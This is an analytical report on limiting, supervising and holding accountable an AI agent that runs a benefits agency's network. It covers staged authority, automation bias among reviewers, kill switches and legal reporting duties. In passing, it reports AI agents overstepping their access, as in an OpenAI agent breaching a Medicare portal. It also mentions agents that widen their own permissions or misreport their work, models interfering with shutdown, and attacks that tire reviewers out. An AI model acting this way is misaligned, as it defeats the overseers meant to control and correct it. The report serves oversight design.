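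These limits would add little to the staff's ordinary work. If 10,000 of the 100,000 yearly changes concern accounts and permissions, a fixed program could handle nine in ten of them by giving each new employee the standard access for the job, leaving staff about four exceptions a day. Of the 400 changes on a typical day, staff would then make six, including those exceptions, the fixed program 36 and the agent up to 358. During an attack, though, the changes left to staff might well be the most urgent ones.

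An agent limited in this way could still stop pension payments with a bad firewall rule, but it could not erase the record of having done so, destroy the last backup or give itself the means to do it again after staff had intervened. These limits would keep the outage from becoming the kind of catastrophe the agency wants no more than once a century.

### Promotion from one rung to the next

Rogers's outage also illustrates the risk of expanding a system's authority because of its good record. The change that caused the outage was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers had initially rated as high risk. Xona Partners found that after five successful phases, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth to "Low". The earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success didn't show that the sixth was safe. Because of the lower rating, staff didn't need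 laboratory tests or senior approval before they deleted a filter that protected the core routers, which crashed within minutes.

An agent's record can mislead in the same way. Skill at patching desktops carries over only partly to payment servers, which have different software and more dependencies. Good behaviour may carry over even less if the agent misbehaves only when the stakes are high.

Important changes are also rarer, so evidence about them builds up slowly. If the agency changes the payment servers' firewall rules 50 times a year, a year without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 changes without a failure, or 60 years. For changes like these, the agency would have to rely on simulation or a formal check of each change, or else keep the agent at "act after approval".

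*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a companion system for repairing network faults, in which an agent can be promoted through five levels, from giving advice to refining its own procedures. To move up, an agent must keep meeting set thresholds for its success rate, speed, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and how often humans override it. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults without human intervention and makes unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, but gives no raw counts.

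Those measures suit routine, reversible repairs. However, speed makes an agent useful without showing that it is safe, and a low override rate could also mean that reviewers have stopped looking closely. The access-control paper, which Malik co-wrote, argues more firmly that agents should never authorise their own high-risk operations, however good their record. The two positions are compatible if a good record earns an agent more authority only over changes that staff can undo.

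For each kind of change, the agency could ask for the following evidence:

| Promotion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Read only to propose | Correct diagnoses of past faults whose causes staff know |
| Propose to act after approval | Hired testers, using the agent's credentials, fail to make an unapproved change |
| Act after approval to act unless vetoed | A long enough clean record on that kind of change, and drills in which staff stop or undo a bad one in time |
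| Act unless vetoed to act alone | The same results with the current model version, and an enforced cap on what one mistake can damage |

The second promotion depends more on the approval software than on the agent, because it gives the agent its first credentials that can change something. For the third, the managers should also look at how the agent handled tickets it couldn't complete as written. If there were 100 such tickets in a year and the agent stopped and asked every time, its rate of overstepping is probably below 3%.

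The cap in the last row could be a staged rollout. The agent might patch 40 machines, then 400, then 4,000, then the rest, waiting a day between stages for problems to appear. A faulty patch that caused problems within a day would break 40 machines instead of 40,000. The waits would add three days, which could be too long for an urgent security fix.

### What should trigger demotion

Malik's system demotes an agent automatically when failures in one category pass a threshold, and can return every agent to an advisory role if failures rise across the board. Choosing a threshold means balancing false alarms against missed problems. Suppose the agency tolerates ten serious but recoverable interruptions a year and demotes the agent after three in one month. An agent that just meets the standard would be demoted by chance about one month in 19. If its failure rate rose fivefold, it would be demoted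 within a month about 79% of the time.

The agency should return the agent to "read only" for every kind of change the first time it tries to reach the logs, widen its own permissions or misreport what it has done, even if the attempt fails and does no harm. Other limits may have prevented the damage, but the attempt is still evidence about the agent's dispositions, which affect all its work. Staff can restore its authority if they find an innocent explanation, such as a badly written ticket.

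Other triggers for demotion do not involve misconduct. A new model version, or an agent whose network has changed greatly, should return to a lower rung until it has passed the tests again. The agency should also demote its agent if the checker or the log server stops working, staff fail a recovery drill, or another organisation reports a serious failure of the same model.

Staff must be able to reduce an agent's authority without its cooperation. Short-lived credentials allow this because staff can stop the issuing software from giving the agent new ones. An agent halfway through patching the payment servers would then lose its access within half an hour, or immediately if the servers also check with the issuing software before each command.

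## Human supervision and the ability to take control back

Staff can cut off the agent's credentials within half an hour, but only if somebody notices the need and somebody can take over the agent's work. Managers who don't fully trust an AI system often put a person in charge of it and hope that the person's judgement will make up for the system's shortcomings. Whether this works depends on what the person can understand, notice and undo.

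### What meaningful human control requires

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no control over anything important. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, which they call tracking and tracing.

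Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on, and keeps doing so when the facts change. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The benefits agency's agent could fail the same way. Suppose it never reboots the payment servers on the last Thursday of the month, and staff assume it is avoiding the pension run. If it has only learned to avoid the last Thursday, it may reboot them during the run when a public holiday moves payments to Wednesday.

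Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. This person doesn't have to be at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering by the time he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. A manager who buys an agent without learning its limits is in a similar position.

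On this account, approving every action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A protective relay can meet both conditions without anyone monitoring it, because an engineer understood it and chose its threshold for good reasons. A reviewer who approves firewall changes without knowing which servers process pension payments does not meet the tracing condition, and appointing her mainly gives the agency someone to blame.

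The account does not specify whose reasons count. The agency's IT director wants uptime, its auditor wants complete records, and its claimants want their money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. The tracing condition is especially hard to meet for a language-model agent because its behaviour is hard to predict, but a manager can at least know what the agent's enforced limits prevent.

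### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers who considered operators unreliable automated as much of their work as they could. The operators kept the tasks nobody knew how to automate, and also had to watch the machine.

People are bad at monitoring displays where little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

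If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. To let the operator check the details, the designers would have to make the computer work at a speed and by a method a person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

Taking over is harder still. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so operators need more skill than normal, but their skills have faded from lack of use. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

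*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The benefits agency has one advantage over a chemical plant, since most of its changes can wait while a reviewer considers them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges were always right.

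Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. In another six events, the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed the bad advice 3.92 times on average. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 81% when it was 94%. Telling supervisors that an agent is fallible is therefore unlikely to be enough.

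Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for those without it. They did worse only where the aid failed. Such an aid is useful to an owner who wants fewer mistakes in total, but it is a poor choice if the owner is counting on people to catch the machine's mistakes.

Expertise helps people somewhat in catching an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

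A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, was more encouraging. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, and false AI findings swayed the inexperienced readers but not the very experienced ones. The agency should therefore choose experienced administrators as supervisors, although their salaries are probably the ones it most hopes to save.

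### Four hundred approvals a day

If the agency keeps its agent at "act after approval" for every change, people must review some 400 changes a day. At five minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, which is work for four to five full-time reviewers. An agency with 60 administrators can spare that many people.

Keeping the reviewers attentive is a bigger problem than paying their salaries. Each of five reviewers would see 80 requests a day, or 20,000 a year. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 changes, each reviewer would see two a year on average. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.99% of the time, and in most months their record would look no worse than a careful colleague's.

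The best recent data on such approvals come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agency reviewer who spent five minutes on each request would reach 50 a little over four hours into the day.

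Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own systems at stake. Dedicated reviewers who spend five minutes on each request would probably do better, but they might add less to an automated check than managers expect. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so the agency would have stopped 89.6% of the commands with both checks, compared with 89% with the automated check alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

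Reviewers often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of those reports, users had switched on automatic approval because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

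Asking for approval less often doesn't by itself stop people from approving actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules for which actions an agent could take and which it had to ask about. They saw fewer prompts about overreaching actions than other participants but approved more of them. Of the 148 overreaching actions their agents carried out, these participants had personally approved 133.

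Refusing an agent's requests may not stop it from pursuing the same task another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended boundary. According to the study, repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust, so it is weak evidence for giving an agent more authority.

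### Using reviewers better

A more reliable agent may make its reviewers worse at catching mistakes and still leave the network safer. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its reviewers, who see mistakes fairly often, catch half of them, so 50 get through. If a new model makes only ten and the reviewers become so inattentive that they catch just one, nine get through.

This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker or an agent with bad intentions, since either may wait until reviewers stop paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Human review is therefore weakest against agents whose intentions managers can't verify, which is the problem they most want it to address.

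The agency could make better use of its reviewers by giving them fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans an agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections may have been a matter of taste, but people were at least reading the plans. If the agency's agent grouped its 400 daily changes into ten plans, one reviewer could spend half an hour on each and finish in five hours. Someone would still have to check that the agent did only what each plan described.

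Managers could also measure reviewers' attention by planting bad requests, much as airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. If managers plant 100 over several months and reviewers catch 40, they will know roughly how much protection the reviews provide. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted requests avoid most of that problem if reviewers know that managers write some of the requests and learn afterwards which ones.

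Supervisors can also watch the agent work and interrupt it when necessary. The Singapore document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have learned which actions to watch. This approach would suit changes that staff can easily reverse, but interrupting the agent cannot restore a deleted backup.

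### Stopping the agent and restoring the network

A supervisor who misses a bad change can still limit the damage if the agency can take control back. In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, according to the Hindustan Times. By this definition, an agent can be out of control before it has done anything wrong if people could not reliably stop it.

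Regulators have begun to ask for a way to take control back from AI systems. In June the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, proposed that the firms it regulates be able to override, suspend or deactivate their AI models, including through a kill switch. A kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, about a week after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In some experiments language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about whether this shows a drive to keep running or confusion over conflicting instructions.

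Stopping the agent leaves its past changes in place. At up to 358 changes a day, it could make nearly 90,000 in a year, and staff who took over would inherit a network they mostly had not configured. They could restore an earlier configuration, but that would undo the good changes along with the bad. If staff check and save a configuration every week, a rollback undoes at most about 1,800 of the agent's changes. Some of those will be security patches, so a rollback may reopen vulnerabilities that attackers know about.

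The panel's definition of control doesn't cover the disruption that stopping an agent could cause. An agency might be able to switch off its agent in a minute but be unable to pay pensions without it. The agency would have control in the panel's sense, but its managers would be very reluctant to use it.

### How Ukraine's utilities restored power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, striking all three within 30 minutes. They had stolen staff credentials and may have been inside the networks for six months or more. According to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers caused the outage by operating the companies' own control systems. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, an American programme on the security of industrial equipment, says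 they opened breakers at more than 50 substations.

They also tried to make recovery difficult. They wiped computers, ruined devices that connected the substations to the control network, and interfered with backup power supplies. They flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

The companies recovered without those computers. Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the companies restored all service within three to six hours. The control systems were still infected, and two months later the companies were still operating under constraints.

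This fallback worked because the breakers had manual controls that the attackers couldn't reach over the network, and because enough people knew how to use them. At Rogers, by contrast, the repair network failed along with the network it was meant to repair. SANS warns that utilities more dependent on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The power outage was also fairly small, so it doesn't show that manual operation could restore a whole national grid.

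The benefits agency can't have staff operate each of its 40,000 machines by hand, but it could arrange an equally crude fallback. Each month it could give its bank an offline copy of the payment file, with instructions to repeat last month's payments if no new file arrives. If 98% of payments don't change from month to month, nearly everyone would get the right amount on time, and staff could correct the rest later.

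### Keeping people who can do the work

The fallback depends on staff, and an agency that delegates most of its administration to an agent will be tempted to employ fewer of them. Before the agency had an agent, its 60 administrators each made about 1,670 changes a year, or nearly seven a day. Under the limits described earlier, staff make six changes a day in total, a fixed program makes another 36, and the agent makes the rest. If the agent stopped, staff would have to make 364 a day.

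| Administrators kept | Changes each makes by hand in a year | Changes they could make in a day without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 400 |
| 30 | 50 | 200 |
| 15 | 100 | 100 |

Keeping all 60 people preserves the agency's capacity but not their skills, because each now makes 25 changes a year instead of 1,670. Keeping 15 would give each more practice, but during a suspension of 12 working days, like the one in June, they could make only about 1,200 of the 4,400 changes needed. These figures optimistically assume that people out of practice work as fast as before.

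Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The agency could switch off its agent for one working day a month. With 30 administrators, each would make about 80 more changes a year, and managers would see which work can't wait. They could then base staffing on that work rather than on the little that the agent leaves undone. If 200 changes a day can't wait, the agency needs about 30 administrators, so it can cut 30 posts rather than the 45 it might have planned.

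Simulated emergencies also help, though Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Junior administrators learn from routine patches and firewall tickets, which the agent would take over. The agency's fallback might therefore work well for ten years and then fail as its experienced staff retire.

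### When going back becomes too expensive

In December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a warning about this kind of dependence. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or undo the change. They want governments and companies to make AI in critical infrastructure more resilient now, before it becomes "prohibitively costly to reverse course". They compare the situation to that of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

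The comparison is apt because no single connection made a utility dependent on the internet. The benefits agency could come to depend on the agent just as gradually, by leaving posts unfilled and letting the agent's supplier build more of the agency's tools. If it kept 15 administrators and then lost the agent, it would need to hire about 40 more. The supplier would know this and could raise its price by almost as much as leaving would cost the agency.

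Pendleton and colleagues also worry that a handful of companies dominate AI. A standby model from another developer makes the agency less dependent on one supplier, but the agency still depends on agents. If a flaw forced 300 similar agencies to stop using agents in the same week, together they would need about 12,000 administrators, and they would all be trying to hire from the same pool.

Critical networks that rely on AI may also supply the power, water and telecommunications that AI needs. A power company whose agent runs in a distant data centre could lose contact with it during a blackout, when the company most needs help restoring the grid. Staff would then have to restart the grid without the agent, even if it had never made a mistake.

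## Who is accountable for what the system does

Suppose the agent stops the pension run and staff restart it three days later. Pensioners whose rent payments bounced will want to know what happened, whose fault it was and who will cover their bank charges. People often combine these questions when they ask who is accountable, but the party at fault may not be the one that explains what happened or covers the charges.

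### Four meanings of accountability

To call a party accountable for a harm can mean that:

- it was a cause, because something it did or failed to do helped bring the harm about
- it owes an explanation to somebody entitled to ask for one
- it is blameworthy, because it acted wrongly and knew or should have known better
- it owes compensation to the people who lost out.

A driver who hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van has caused an injury and owes the police an explanation, but may not be to blame. A minister may have to explain to parliament mistakes made by officials she has never met. In English law, the keeper of an escaped tiger generally has to pay for the damage it does, even if the cage was good.

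An AI agent can cause harm and produce an explanation for it, but the explanation is just more output from the system under investigation. The agent has no money to pay compensation, and blaming it achieves little, since it doesn't fear for its job or pension as a human administrator does. So either people or organisations take the blame and pay compensation, or nobody does.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

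Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some machines the answer is nobody. One of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
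2. Somebody has that control over an ordinary machine. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
3. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour, which comes partly from experience and is stored in a form nobody can read.
4. The operator often cannot control it either, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
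5. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias adds that society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Premise 3 only partly fits the benefits agency's agent. Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while in use, whereas most language models keep the same weights between updates. The agency can at least test the version it runs, but it still can't predict each of the agent's actions, so the premise is close enough to true.

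The usual reply is that whoever deploys a machine decides whether and where to use it, and is responsible for that decision. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is the main one for the agency. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 changes, managers who let it make 100,000 a year know to expect about ten such mistakes, even though they can't know which changes will go wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. That standard is too strict. We blame a haulage company for a crash if it sent out lorries with worn brakes, even though it couldn't predict which one would crash.

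Premise 1 also assumes a demanding standard of responsibility. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang et al., 2025) distinguishes two standards. Culpability requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the particular facts, while negligence requires only that a party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The responsibility gap looks wide under culpability but much narrower under negligence.

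There may still be failures for which nobody is to blame. A careful agency might test its agent, limit its authority and keep good backups, and then suffer a kind of failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Those harmed can still be compensated, because the law can make a blameless party pay, as it does with the keeper of a tiger. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the problem look bigger than it is.

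The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. Better records can reduce this problem, but not the lack of control.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for what a system did tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

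One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But the control room didn't show the operators the reactor's water level or that workers had left important valves closed two days earlier. Managers had also cut corners on valve tests and had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

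Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, and the idea of a crumple zone shouldn't excuse every operator. Her article opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. American investigators later found that the driver had been watching her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control over the car, but the investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company.

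At the benefits agency, the official who approves the agent's changes is the obvious crumple zone. Before blaming her for a bad change, managers should ask whether she had the information to recognise it, the time to check it, and the authority to refuse it without getting into trouble for delays. If she lacked any of these, the people who designed her job deserve more of the blame.

It helps to make a senior person answerable in advance. Services Australia, which runs public health insurance and pays welfare benefits, has named a general manager as its accountable official for AI, according to a copy of its AI statement kept by ANU Cybernetics. A general manager has more power than a reviewer to delay a project or pay for more testing, so it is fairer to blame the manager for a poor system.

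### One failure traced through four parties

Suppose the agent removes a network route that looks unused. The payment servers need it once a month to check their certificates against the forgotten machine from 2019, so 300,000 pensions arrive three days late. Investigators find that four parties contributed:

- The model's developer had released an update two weeks earlier that made the model keener to tidy up old settings. Its testers had noticed, but the release notes didn't mention it.
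- The integrator, the company that built the agent around the model, had designed an approval screen that said "Remove unused route" but didn't show when the route last carried traffic.
- The agency had never listed the old machine in its inventory, and it had skipped its usual tests after the update.
- The approving official had spent 40 seconds on the request, which was her 71st that day.

The developer, the agency, the integrator and the official all contributed to the delay, since the pensions would probably have arrived on time if any one of them had acted differently. The developer, which kept quiet about a change it knew of, and the agency, which ignored its own procedure, deserve most of the blame. The integrator designed the screen carelessly. The official deserves the least blame, because the screen hid the one fact that might have made her refuse.

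The pensioners' claim should be against the agency, which owed them the money. That is much easier for them than suing a foreign AI developer over a bank charge. The agency can then try to recover its costs from the two companies.

Nobody could establish any of this without records, and each party holds different ones.

| Party | What it has to explain | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the new version behaves differently, and when staff knew | Model versions, test results, dated internal reports |
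| Integrator | Why the screen omitted the route's traffic | The agent's instructions, its tool calls, each screen as displayed |
| Agency | Why it missed the machine and skipped the tests | Inventory, decisions on risk and who made them, a log of every change |
| Approving official | Why she approved the request | What she saw, how long she had, any concerns she raised |

Investigators can match the records if each one carries the same reference number for the change. Without that number, they may have four accurate logs and no way to tell which entries belong together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log of everything agents send one another, and human-readable logs of tool use. They also warn that agents' logs are very large and often repetitive. An agency might therefore keep commands and approvals for years but the agent's written reasoning for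 only a few months.

The agent must not be able to change or delete these records, because investigators can't recreate them later. An agent may respond differently to an identical prompt, so running it again won't show why it removed the route. Asking it won't show this either, since it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. An agent that could edit the log could also destroy the official's best defence. The four parties will also have reasons to edit the log once they start arguing over who pays, so no single party should control the only copy.

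### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Providers of such systems must build in automatic logging. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and keep the logs for at least six months.

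Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported that month.

The benefits agency might escape these duties even then. A pension network isn't on the list, and an agent that patches servers is not obviously a safety component. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that affect them, but exempts critical infrastructure systems even when they do qualify. A household that loses power because of an agent's decision therefore can't use that right to find out why.

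NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, applies whether or not an operator uses AI. Senior managers must approve their organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must allow them to be held liable for breaches. For the most important operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 also covers central government bodies, but it leaves national rules on officials' liability in place and lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies. The directors of a power company may therefore face more serious consequences than the managers of a government agency.

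California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it does not require them to commission an audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The commitments in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 go further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that lied to its customers about complying with it might still break consumer protection law.

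Rules on reporting incidents are more specific.

| Rule | Who reports | Time allowed after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The network's operator | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, about a month for a final report |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | The provider of a high-risk system that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California | The developer of a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
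| New York, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer | 72 hours |

The thresholds matter as much as the deadlines, because California's duty covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. An agent could break into a pension network without triggering that part of the law if nobody was hurt.

The federal government was still working on its own rules. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist, citing Reuters, reports that Trump's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to deliver a report. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is responsible for drafting protocols for AI companies to report cyber incidents. The task force also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could share information about flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects some of this sharing was about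 to expire.

Protecting people who report incidents makes it easier to find out what happened, but it can make it harder to assign blame and compensate victims. Aviation handles this by separating explanation from blame and compensation. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty, and courts can't use the official accident investigators' reports to decide damages. Injured passengers can still sue using other evidence. AI companies could have a similar arrangement, as long as reporting an incident doesn't exempt them from paying compensation.

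### The Medicare portal

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent turned to the benefits agency Services Australia and its statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It breached the portal early on 19 June 2026, Australian time.

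The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the effect on privacy as minor.

OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of old runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email.

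The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough". He said the company had wanted more facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

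It is easier to blame people for the delay than for the break-in. People at OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks before they told the agency, while a defender of the responsibility gap could argue that nobody there chose to attack Medicare or could have predicted it. During those weeks they knew of a way into a government server that its owner didn't know about, and somebody else could have found and used it. Wanting more facts is a poor excuse for the delay, since a company can send a short warning before it finishes investigating. NIS2 already requires operators to report in that order.

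OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report quickly. In September the company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because reporting deadlines start only once someone knows of an incident.

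Services Australia's accountable official for AI couldn't have prevented any of this by overseeing the agency's own systems, because the agent belonged to somebody else. The agency also depended on OpenAI to learn most of what the agent did and why. Parliament got an explanation and an apology within four months, but only because OpenAI had kept its records, searched them and chosen to disclose what it found.

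The Australian government's response is less definite than some headlines suggested. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, in a bill planned for 2027. But the official review, as quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and the government has not published the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date.

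One proposal is a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* explains that it could apply to a company whose model did something harmful that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anybody intended or predicted the particular act, which avoids much of Matthias's argument. British companies have faced a similar offence for bribery since 2011.

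*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) argues that developers should also have to preserve the evidence and tell the organisations affected. The Medicare case supports both requirements. Without the old records, there would have been nothing to find in August, and Services Australia wouldn't have learned from a report to another country's regulator that it needed to fix its server.

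### When losses exceed what a firm can pay

The threat of paying compensation can make companies careful, but only up to the amount they could pay. Suppose the agency's integrator is worth €20 million, and its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a failure that costs €2 billion. The expected loss to society is €2 million a year, but the firm's is only €20,000 because it can't lose more than it has.

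Suppose a safeguard costs €200,000 a year and halves the chance of failure. On average, it would save society €1 million a year but save the firm only €10,000. A firm that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it.

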